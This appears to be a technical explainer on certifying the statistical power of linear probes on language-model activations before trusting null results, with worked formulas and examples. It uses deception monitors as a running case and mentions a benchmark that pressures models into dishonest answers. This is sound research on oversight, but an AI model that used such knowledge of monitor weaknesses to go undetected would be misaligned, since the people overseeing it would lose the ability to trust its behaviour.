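# Statistical power certification for linear probes: testing whether a probe could find a planted effect before trusting a null result

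## Linear probes, null results and statistical power

Statistical power certification checks whether a linear probe could detect an effect of a given size before researchers trust a null result. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, usually a language model, to learn whether the network carries information about some property, such as the grammatical role of a word or the falsehood of a statement. If the probe scores no better than guessing, the property may be missing from the network, or the probe may have been unable to pick it up. To narrow this ambiguity, researchers plant an effect of known size, run the same analysis on it many times, and count how often the analysis detects it.

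### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one), and later layers take these activations as input. The activations that Sion (2026) recorded in *Before the Choice* from Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model, had 5,376 numbers each.

A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

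s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b a constant and s the score. For a yes-or-no property, logistic regression converts s into a probability and chooses the w and b that make the labels of the training examples as likely as possible. Training the probe does not change the language model. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. Logistic regression can also handle more than two classes. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses a nine-way logistic regression to predict which sentence the experimenters injected into a model, based on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

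Scores on the training examples are nearly useless, because a linear classifier with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can usually fit any labelling, including a random one. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out examples. Some of the auxiliary probes in Sion's study scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on their training data and between 0.24 and 0.31 on held-out data. The split also has to keep near-duplicates together, so the introspection study assigned each whole passage to either the training set or the held-out set.

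The usual summary of held-out performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if a deception probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cutoff and is not inflated by always predicting the more common class.

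Reported probe scores can be very close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses an earlier probe for benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data. The probe scored 0.519 to 0.540 on models whose trainers had deliberately included the test items once or twice. A statistical test is needed to judge whether such a score differs from 0.5 by more than luck.

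### Errors, power and intervals

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the activations carry no usable information about the property. To see what AUROCs chance alone produces, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels, refit the probe and record its AUROC. They reject the null hypothesis if the AUROC with the real labels is higher than nearly all of those with shuffled labels.

A null result is a test outcome that does not reject the null hypothesis. For example, if the deception probe scores 0.54 and a quarter of the shuffled runs score at least as high, the result is null.

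The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when no effect is present. Researchers commonly set it at 0.05. At that rate, a thousand probes trained on coin-flip labels would produce about fifty false positives.

Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size is present. For example, a probe whose direction would reach an AUROC of 0.56 on unlimited test data has a power of about 0.27 with 50 positive and 50 negative held-out examples, so a study of that size would miss the effect nearly three times in four. With 500 of each, the power is about 0.95. These illustrative figures use the normal approximation and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

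The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 0.80. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of images that lead models to comply with harmful requests, reports one for each model tested. With 313 prompts, the smallest detectable change in attack success was 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. In a follow-up with 119 prompts, it was 13.1 points. The observed change in the follow-up was 6 points, so the paper calls that comparison underpowered.

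A confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, it would contain the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, usually 95%. Power is often an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval too. If a test detects a planted effect in 170 of 200 reruns, the estimated power is 0.85, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's formula) runs from about 0.79 to 0.89, so the true power could be just under 0.80.

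### What a null result can mean

At least five different situations can produce the same null:

- The property is absent from the activations.
- The model encodes it non-linearly. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, each feature may be easy to read while no single direction separates the classes.
- The information sits at another layer or token. A probe at the last token of the prompt is no guide to what the model computes midway through its answer.
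- The effect is real but too weak for the sample, as with the 50 and 50 examples above.
- Something in the pipeline destroyed the signal: misaligned labels, the wrong token index, a badly chosen preprocessing step.

Sion's study turned out to have a flaw of the last sort. Gemma had to choose between two paths in a small maze-like graph described in text, and the probe had to identify, from six candidates, a state on the path not taken. The probe was a close relative of a linear one and compared the activation with a vector for each candidate label. It succeeded on both members of a matched pair 2.0% of the time, slightly below the 2.8% expected from uniform guessing, while a simple baseline using text features and the model's choice reached 19.5%. Sion does not conclude from this that the model fails to represent the path not taken. Later diagnostics suggested that the problem lay in the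 candidate vectors, which Sion had computed out of context. With vectors of that kind, a decoder could not reliably recover even certain labels printed in the prompt.

The token position at which a measurement is taken can matter just as much. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much of a given direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies inside a subspace built from moral content. This measure is geometric, but it shares the logic of a probe. At the token where the model settles whether to refuse a request, directions already known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, 0.557. A low score there would therefore not have been evidence that a new direction wasn't moral.

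Some of this asymmetry is mathematical. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) explains that if a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's representations of them must differ, but equal outputs don't show that the representations are the same. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score, so a difference at right angles to its weight vector w doesn't change the score.

Belinkov (2021), in the field's standard survey, *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the probed model, the data used to train that model and the data used to train the probe. A low score can come from any of the four. Belinkov reports that researchers have nonetheless read low accuracy as a sign that the information is not represented, or not in a useful form, and that few had studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results. Braun,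 citing the survey, calls a probe's failure "weak evidence of absence", because it shows at most that no linear classifier can read the property at the point where the researchers took the activations. An underpowered study does not show even that, because it can miss a weak linear signal at that point. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tests causal claims about how models explain their own answers and concludes from a failed test only that the claim is "not established".

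A more optimistic view comes from *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, which holds that if all attempted probes fail, researchers gain strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The two positions are closer than they look, because the strength of that evidence depends on the probes' power, which is how likely they were to succeed if the information was there.

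### How far a null should move belief

Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. Let π be the probability, before the test, that an effect of the stated size exists, and let α be the false positive rate. A null occurs with probability 1 − power if the effect exists and 1 − α if it does not. After a null, therefore:

P(effect | null) = π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

With π = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

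| Power | Chance of a null if the effect exists | Probability of the effect after a null | Shift in odds towards absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.0 times |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.3 times |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 4.8 times |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 19 times |

At power 0.05, the test rejects equally often with and without the effect, so a null result gives no information about whether the effect exists. At power 0.28, a null result lowers the probability of an effect from 0.50 to 0.43, a change few people would notice in their own judgement. The last column is a Bayes factor, the ratio by which data shift the odds between two hypotheses. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, cite conventional levels of 3 for substantial evidence and 10 for strong evidence. By these levels, a null result at the customary power of 0.80 is substantial evidence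 that the effect is absent, and strong evidence requires power of about 0.905.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who was 90% confident that the effect exists should still be about 65% confident after a null result at power 0.80.

The same arithmetic applies when many probes fail. Five independent nulls at power 0.28 would together lower a probability of 0.5 to about 0.20, which gives the optimistic view some support. But probes rarely fail independently. Five linear probes at the same token will all miss a non-linear encoding, and after the first null the other four add little evidence.

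Pawel and colleagues found the underlying mistake in replication research, where several large projects counted a replication as successful when neither the original result nor the repeat was significant. Under that rule, a team can nearly always succeed by collecting too little data. Their preferred remedies are Bayes factors and equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

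In AI safety, this mistake could be harmful. Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a model, whether its activations separate deceptive answers from honest ones. The team fits a probe at one layer, tests it on 50 answers of each kind, gets an AUROC of 0.54 and reports that the model shows no internal sign of deception. Managers who believe the report might drop a monitoring step or approve a riskier deployment. But if a real signal would have a true AUROC of 0.56, the test had power of only about 0.27, and a reader who gave even odds that the signal existed should have lowered that probability only to 0.43. The reported AUROC may be accurate, but the test is nearly uninformative about whether the signal exists and doesn't justify relaxing safeguards.

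### Why random-label controls do not help here

Probing research already has a well-known safeguard against the opposite error, which is trusting a probe's success too readily. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) describes Hewitt's work with Percy Liang on this problem. A flexible probe may learn the task from its training labels, and its accuracy may then reflect little about the model. Hewitt and Liang therefore add a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. No language model can have learned these tags beforehand, so a probe can score well only by memorising them. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity.

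A small neural-network probe reached 97.1% tagging accuracy on a baseline representation with random contextual processing, and 97.0% on the second layer of ELMo, an older trained language model. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training had contributed nothing. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher for ELMo, which indicated that probes on ELMo relied less on memorised word identities. Linear probes were considerably more selective than neural-network probes, which is one reason to prefer them.

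None of this measures the chance of missing an effect. A probe with a bug that makes it output the same score for every input cannot memorise random labels, so it passes the control-task check. It will also miss every real property, however strongly the model encodes it. Shuffling labels to set the test's threshold has the same limit, because it shows only how the test behaves when there is no signal.

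*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from outside probing. It introduces a test for simplified descriptions of physical systems. The test rejected all 72 empty candidates and accepted all 24 genuine ones when the experimenters supplied the correct simplification. When an algorithm had to estimate the simplification from data, the test accepted only 17 of the 24 genuine candidates. This drop could not be predicted from the test's perfect results on empty candidates.

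*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing DNA sequences, runs both kinds of check with every analysis, one with shuffled labels and one with labels simulated from five known features. According to the paper, the simulated labels are needed because a null result is worth reporting if the analysis would have found a planted effect of comparable size, and worth much less otherwise.

### Power certification

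Power certification tests whether a probing pipeline could detect a planted effect before researchers trust its null result. Researchers plant an effect of known size in the data or in the model. They rerun the whole pipeline, including splitting, fitting and testing, many times with fresh randomness and calculate the share of reruns in which the test rejects the null hypothesis. They certify the pipeline only if the lower end of a confidence interval on that share exceeds a target set in advance. If the pipeline is certified, a null result on the real data counts as evidence against effects at least as large and as easy for the probe to read as the planted one.

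The practice is emerging and has no common standard or settled name. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) requires power of at least 0.80 and reports detecting the planted effect in all 200 runs in each of two settings. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) also aims for 0.80 and allows its certificates a 5% failure rate, though its probes read a model's losses rather than its activations. Eftekharizadeh set a target of 0.90 but went ahead with one model at 0.860 and recorded the shortfall. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistics with and without a planted effect before measuring any model, and three of the six simulations led it to reject a design.

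Checks also vary in how much of the pipeline they cover, which can matter more than the threshold. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) injected a known shift at one fixed site in a model and reran the probe there. The real analysis, however, first searched for promising sites, and the paper acknowledges that the fixed-site check cannot calibrate the search and the probe together.

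## Choosing the smallest effect that matters and the amount of data

A power certificate covers only effects at least as large as the planted one, so researchers have to decide how large an effect to plant and then collect enough data to detect it. They need to choose the size before they see the probe's real score. Otherwise, after a null result, they could claim that the only effects that mattered were those large enough for their study to detect.

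### Scales for measuring an effect

Planting is easiest in units of separation, written δ: the distance between the two class means along the signal direction, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the separation fixes the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares one score from each class, and the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the standard deviation of a single score. With balanced classes and a cutoff halfway between the means, accuracy is Φ(δ/2). A fourth scale is the amount of information the activation gives about the label, measured in nats. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

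| Separation δ | Best linear AUROC | Best accuracy | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.337 |

Strong effects of very different sizes can have the same AUROC. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed six open-weight models with pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic term, such as "man" and "woman". The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, although the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40.

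Effect sizes in nats have a different drawback, because they measure what the best possible predictor could extract, linear or not. If the model encodes a label non-linearly, the effect can be the full 0.693 nats while every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The size in nats also doesn't determine how easily a test will find the effect. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* planted a signal of about 0.005 nats in two settings and used a small neural network as the probe. Comparing the probe's loss with and without the signal detected it in none of the 20 runs in either setting, while a permutation test on the same data detected it in 11 runs in one setting and 10 in the other.

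Researchers also have to check what score their method gives when there is no effect. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a pipeline that tries 17 layers and keeps the best one on a validation sample. A random direction put through that pipeline scored an average AUROC of 0.714, so the paper compares its detector's 0.952 with that figure instead of 0.5. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) measures how far its probes' accuracy exceeds chance, and refits them 200 times per model to see what margin arises with no effect. The 95th percentile of those margins was 12.5 percentage points, so a true margin of five points would usually go unnoticed.

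### Starting from a decision

The best guide to the smallest effect worth detecting is the decision that depends on the result. Suppose a developer would deploy a deception monitor only if it caught half of all deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. With normal scores, this takes a separation of δ = 2.33, or an AUROC of 0.95. A null result with high power at that size would be a good reason to drop the monitor, but not to conclude that the model has no internal sign of deception. A signal with δ = 1 would still be real, even though it would catch only 9% of deceptive answers at the same false alarm rate.

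Braun states the target as the number of times a test item appeared in a model's training data, a unit that needs no statistical translation. If the contamination probe can detect items that appeared word for word four times or fewer, Braun would count it as a usable auditing tool. If the probe needs many more exposures, Braun would report the smallest detectable number as a limit on what activation probing can achieve.

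I would be wary of running a small pilot study instead and adopting whatever effect it shows, for reasons that are clear in Hai and Li's results.

With 768 dimensions, 300 examples and no true separation, the obvious estimate of δ was 3.24. Estimating the direction on half the data and measuring the separation on the other half reduced it to 0.50. Artificial prompts also inflate the estimate. When a language model paraphrased the templated sentences into more natural ones, the measured separations fell by roughly half, and the separation for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

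In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to use such a pilot to estimate how much data it takes to distinguish two probing set-ups, for example the same probe on two different language models. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two probes classifies correctly and gives a significant result if these favour one probe by more than chance would explain. To estimate power, they drew many samples from the test data, ran the test on each and calculated the share of significant results, aiming for at least 0.80. When they compared GloVe word vectors with copies to which they had added random noise of variance 0.1, 1,024 test items were enough. With noise of variance 0.03, they needed up to 16,384.

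To choose the training set size, Zhu and colleagues put half the accuracy gap from the pilot into a bound from learning theory. The recommended size varied widely with the pilot used. For one comparison between BERT, a trained language model, and GloVe, it ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples. Their bound also uses the wrong number of possible classifiers. For a probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, the paper gives 2³² × (D + 1), but the correct number is 2^(32 × (D + 1)). With D = 4,096 and 65,536 training examples, the corrected bound allows an accuracy error of more than 1, so it rules nothing out. The power simulations do not depend on this bound and remain a useful precedent, though they compare two probes rather than testing one against chance.

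### Noise from the held-out set

Even a probe with no signal will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. If its scores have no ties and no relation to the labels, the variance of its AUROC is known exactly:

σ₀² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative held-out examples. With 100 of each, σ₀² is 201/120,000, so the standard deviation σ₀ is 0.041.

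A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the AUROC exceeds 0.5 + 1.645σ₀, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. For 80% power, the probe's true AUROC has to lie a further 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold. The minimum detectable AUROC is therefore:

0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842)σ₀ = 0.5 + 2.487σ₀

With 100 held-out examples per class, the threshold is 0.567 and the minimum detectable AUROC is 0.60. With 1,000 per class, the minimum is 0.53. Ten times the data shrinks the minimum's distance from 0.5 by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The calculation assumes the AUROC has the same spread with and without the effect, which is a good approximation this close to 0.5.

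All of this concerns the probe the researchers fitted. For that probe to have a true AUROC of 0.60, the activations may need to contain a much stronger signal than 0.60 suggests.

### The detectability theorem

Hai and Li turn the same reasoning into a theorem about audits for demographic bias. Most ordinary text does not mention the attribute that an auditor is looking for, and this dilutes the signal. Their model has a purity p, the fraction of texts that carry a demographic marker. (The paper writes α for purity and s for separation.) The marked texts of the two classes form normal clusters with separation δ, and the neutral texts form a cluster midway between them. The best AUROC that any linear probe can reach is then:

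A(p) = p²Φ(δ/√2) + 2p(1 − p)Φ(δ/(2√2)) + (1 − p)²/2

The three terms cover the possible pairs of one positive and one negative text. The two texts are a full separation apart if both are marked, and half a separation apart if only one is. If both are neutral, the comparison is no better than chance.

According to the theorem, a test reaches the desired power when A(p) − 0.5 is at least (z₁ + z₂)σ₀, where z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the false positive rate and the power. These are the 1.645 and 0.842 used above. For n held-out texts in two equal classes, σ₀² is about 1/(3n), which gives the sample size:

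n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3[A(p) − 0.5]²)

If δ = 1 and p = 0.3, then A(p) = 0.09 × 0.760 + 0.42 × 0.638 + 0.245 = 0.5815, and n must be at least 6.18 / (3 × 0.0815²), or about 310 texts. If every text carries a marker, A(p) rises to 0.76 and 31 texts are enough.

The theorem does not account for error in fitting the probe. It uses A(p), the AUROC of the ideal direction, which an auditor with a finite training set can only estimate. In Hai and Li's simulations, fitted probes needed a purity 2 to 2.5 times higher than the theorem's threshold, which is equivalent to needing roughly four to six times as many texts. Hai and Li acknowledge this gap, but in their recommended procedure, auditors still use the theorem alone to choose the sample size and then report any non-detection as a "powered" null, a label that can be badly wrong when the signal is weak.

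The procedure corrects for cross-validation, in which each example is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another. In valid simulations with no signal, the standard deviation of the pooled AUROC was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, so the test uses 1.4σ₀. This nearly doubles the required sample. The correction isn't needed with a single held-out set.

### The cost of fitting the probe

The amount of data needed is easiest to calculate for a mean-difference probe, whose weight vector w is the mean activation of the positive training examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. Suppose there are N training examples, half in each class, and the activations have d dimensions that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 within each class.

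Each class average is computed from N/2 examples, so its error has variance 2/N in each dimension, and the error in the difference between the two averages has variance 4/N. Over all d dimensions, the squared length of that error is about 4d/N. The squared length of w is therefore about δ² + 4d/N, of which only δ² comes from the signal.

On new examples, the average scores of the two classes differ by about δ², and the standard deviation within each class equals the length of w. Dividing one by the other gives the separation that the fitted probe achieves:

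effective separation = δ² / √(δ² + 4d/N)

AUROC = Φ(effective separation / √2)

Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues (2014) prove a general version of this formula in *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule*, for a classifier that assigns each example to the class with the nearer average. Their result holds in the limit where d and N grow together, and it reduces to this formula when the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

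The running example uses activations with 4,096 dimensions, a signal with δ = 1 and 100 held-out examples per class. The best possible linear probe has an AUROC of 0.76, far above the minimum detectable value of 0.60, so the study appears to have enough power if we ignore the AUROC lost by fitting the probe to limited training data.

| Training examples N | Effective separation | Average AUROC | Power |
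|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.76 | Over 0.99 |

With 400 training examples, the squared length of the error in w is 41, compared with 1 for the signal, so the fitted direction is mostly noise. The study would miss an ordinary linear signal about 70% of the time. With the 31 held-out examples that the detectability theorem gives for this δ, power would be only about 0.11.

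Reaching 80% power with 100 held-out examples per class takes about 2,500 training examples, or 2,700 examples in total. A more even split gives the same power with half as much data, using about 650 training examples and 340 held-out examples per class, or about 1,330 in total. Training on fewer examples produces a weaker probe, with an AUROC of 0.555, but the larger test set is enough to distinguish that from chance.

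These figures assume normal distributions with the same spread in both classes, balanced data, and uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance. Real activations are correlated, and a few directions often have far more variance than the rest. Watanabe and colleagues' general formula replaces d with an effective number of dimensions. If the signal lies along one of the principal axes of the noise, this number is the sum of the squared variances along all the axes, divided by the squared variance along the signal's axis.

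A probe's power can depend heavily on which axis carries the signal. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 axes have variance 20 and the others about 0.52, which keeps the average at 1. For a signal with δ = 1 along a high-variance axis, the effective dimension is about 103, and a probe trained on 400 examples reaches an AUROC of 0.69. For the same δ and number of examples along a low-variance axis, the effective dimension is about 149,000 and the AUROC is 0.51. The best possible AUROC for a linear probe is 0.76 in both cases. A probe that rescales the axes before fitting would give different results again. The formula is therefore useful for planning, but only rerunning the actual pipeline on the actual activations can establish the pipeline's power.

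### When a handful of examples is enough

Other results with small samples are much more encouraging. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer who has thousands of examples of good behaviour and only a few of misbehaviour. They trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models into contradicting correct answers they had given under neutral conditions.

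For each number of positive examples, one experiment compared balanced training with training on all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), using ten random shuffles and balanced held-out test sets. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. Doubling the positives with synthetic spam written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as adding the same number of real examples, but performance fell when the synthetic examples outnumbered the real ones many times over.

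The fitting formula explains most of this pattern. With unequal classes, 4/N becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ now count training examples. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term, so it can at most halve the noise compared with balanced training. For a signal with δ = 5 in 4,096 dimensions and ten positives, increasing the negatives from ten to 1,750 raises the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 raises it only from 0.96 to 0.98.

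The formula also shows why strong signals need so few examples. In the running example, the number of balanced training examples required for 80% power falls steeply as δ rises:

| Separation δ | Best linear AUROC | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | About 75,000 |
| 1 | 0.76 | About 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.92 | About 140 |
| 4 | 0.998 | About 9 |

Spam is probably near the bottom of this table. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe it as a relatively simple concept for modern models, and they kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly, which tends to remove the weakest examples. Their result is encouraging for developers who want to monitor a concept that a model represents strongly. It doesn't justify trusting a null result from ten positive examples, because with δ = 1 the same ten positives and 1,750 negatives would produce an AUROC of about 0.51.

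### Counting independent examples

Every formula above assumes that the examples are independent, an assumption that is easy to break with language model activations. Each token in a prompt has its own activation, so 100 prompts per class with 50 tokens each give 5,000 activations per class. The tokens in a prompt share its topic, wording and usually its label, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about the property.

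If researchers treat all 5,000 activations as independent, they calculate a σ₀ of 0.006 and reject the null hypothesis at any AUROC above 0.51. But if the scores within a prompt have a correlation of just 0.2, the 5,000 activations carry about as much information as 460 independent ones, and the nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of about 31%. If all tokens in a prompt receive the same score, the rate is about 41%, and the right sample size is the number of prompts, 100 per class.

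Prompts can also depend on each other. Twenty paraphrases of one question, or one template filled with twenty names, form an item family, and the family is then the independent unit. Hai and Li keep both members of a sentence pair, and all sentences built on the same context, in the same fold. They also simulated a study that draws 1,000 examples from a pool of 680 sentences, so some repeat. Even with their correction for cross-validation, the false positive rate was 12% instead of 5%.

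The same rule applies to training data, where 400 examples from 40 families reduce fitting noise less than 400 unrelated examples would. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* applies the rule in its audits by capping the number of probed items at the number of independent item clusters and reporting an effective sample size with every test.

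## Building a planted effect

After choosing an effect size and a sample size, researchers need data that contain an effect of that size. They can plant the effect at several points, from the training of the model to its finished activations. Planting it in the activations gives the most control over its size but tests only the steps that follow. Planting it earlier tests more of the steps a real signal would pass through, but researchers are then less sure how strong the effect is when it reaches the probe.

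### Simulated activations

The easiest method is to generate activations as random numbers and shift one class along a known direction. Because the researchers know every property of the simulated data, it is useful for checking formulas and catching faulty statistics. Hai and Li simulated 35 combinations of separation and purity, and when they scored the examples along the true signal direction, the AUROC matched their formula to within 0.006. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also used its simulations to check that each statistic rises with the size of the planted effect. A statistic that fails this check may still detect an effect but can't measure its size.

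Simulated activations are generated without a language model and can be much easier to probe than real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations for testing sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into candidate features. Linear probes for its 4,096 most frequent features reached a mean AUROC of 0.9999, so such data is a very easy test for a pipeline.

Braun tested a contamination protocol that corrects for ordinary differences in wording between two sets of test items. It worked well on two simulators, one built to resemble a real transformer, but in both, the protocol's measure of wording came from the same variable that made the items differ. On real text, the measure was only a rough proxy, and the correction became very noisy, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. When Braun allowed for this noise, the p-value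 of the paper's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### A recipe for real activations

Adding a signal to real activations preserves their correlations, outliers and unequal variances. For a yes-or-no property, the steps are:

1. Collect activations that don't contain the effect. For a deception probe, these could come from honest answers only.
2. Sort the examples into matched groups, for example by topic and length, and assign half of each group to the positive class at random. If all paraphrases of a question share a label in the real study, they should share one here.
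3. Choose a direction v of length 1 and calculate s, the standard deviation of the activations along v within each class.
4. Add ε·s·v to every activation in the positive class, where ε is the chosen effect size.
5. Run the complete pipeline, from preprocessing to the final test.
6. Repeat with new labels, many directions and several values of ε, including zero.

The class means then differ along v by ε within-class standard deviations on average, so the separation δ equals ε. For example, if s is 1.96 and ε is 0.5, each positive activation moves by 0.98. The random labels also produce a chance difference between the classes. With 400 examples, this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a planted separation of 0.2 will often come out as 0.1 or 0.3. Researchers should leave this variation in, because real samples have it too.

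Researchers need to add the signal before any standardisation or dimension reduction. Otherwise, the test can't detect whether one of these steps destroys the signal.

The runs with ε = 0 check that the pipeline doesn't find effects in data that have none. Braun recommends a version of this check that splits the comparison items into two random halves, runs the whole protocol on them, and repeats this 20 times. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The runs with other values of ε show where detection begins. Reblitz-Richardson recommends running a graded series like this before reporting a null result.

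The recipe can't detect mistakes made before the activations reach the pipeline. If the code extracts activations from the wrong token, the researchers add the signal to those activations, and the probe finds it there. The recipe also can't detect errors in the real labels, because it replaces them.

Another method leaves the activations unchanged and generates the labels. Researchers choose a direction and draw each label from a probability that rises with the activation's position along it:

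P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bz))

Here z is the position in standard deviations from the mean, and b sets the strength of the effect. If z is normally distributed, b = 1 gives a separation of about 0.9. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* combines the two methods. It draws labels from a fitted probability model, then adds a signal of known size in nats.

Generated labels test the pipeline on unmodified activations, but they still leave out labelling errors and don't test whether the model would represent the property. They also separate the class means along every direction correlated with v, whereas the recipe separates them along v alone. A probe can therefore have different power in the two cases even if v and δ are the same.

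### Why the same length can be easy or hard to find

The length, or norm, of the added vector is a poor guide to how easily a probe can find a planted signal, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Researchers nevertheless sometimes describe planted signals by their norm.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give variances for layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, which they probed for the birth years of named people. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares and others by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Suppose researchers add a vector of length 1 to the positive class along one of three directions. The separation is then 1 divided by the standard deviation along that direction:

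| Direction | Variance | Standard deviation s | Separation δ | AUROC along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.021 | 0.145 | 6.9 | Over 0.999 |
| Ridge probe | 3.83 | 1.96 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Greatest variance | 25,570 | 160 | 0.006 | 0.502 |

Adding a vector of the same length produces a nearly perfect signal in the first row and an almost undetectable one in the last. To reach δ = 1, the vector would need a length of 0.145 in the first row and 160 in the last. The calculation treats the overall variances as within-class variances and assumes normal scores. Multiplying by s, as the recipe does, gives all three signals the same separation.

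Even then, the pipeline may not treat them equally. Emneby and colleagues show that along a principal component with variance σ², ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by:

σ² / (σ² + λ/n)

Here λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. With their values of λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, a component with variance 0.021 keeps 1.7% of its weight, one with variance 3.83 keeps 75%, and the largest keeps nearly all of it.

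Dimension reduction can remove even more of a planted effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of hallucination probes, keeps only the 97 to 184 principal components that account for 95% of the variance. An effect with δ = 1 planted along a component with variance 0.021 raises that variance by only about 0.005, so a step like this would almost certainly discard it, even though the best possible linear probe on the original activations would have an AUROC of 0.76.

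Whether this loss matters depends on where real signals lie. Emneby and colleagues tested which directions Llama uses for birth years by swapping the activation's component along a direction between two people, then measuring the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the second person's birth decade. Swapping along the least-squares direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no change. The ridge direction reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained to make the swap work, which had variance 8.28, reduced it to 6.4. For this feature, planting effects only in the lowest-variance or highest-variance directions would therefore be unrealistic. However, the evidence covers one feature in one language model, and Emneby and colleagues don't claim that the directions a model uses must have high variance.

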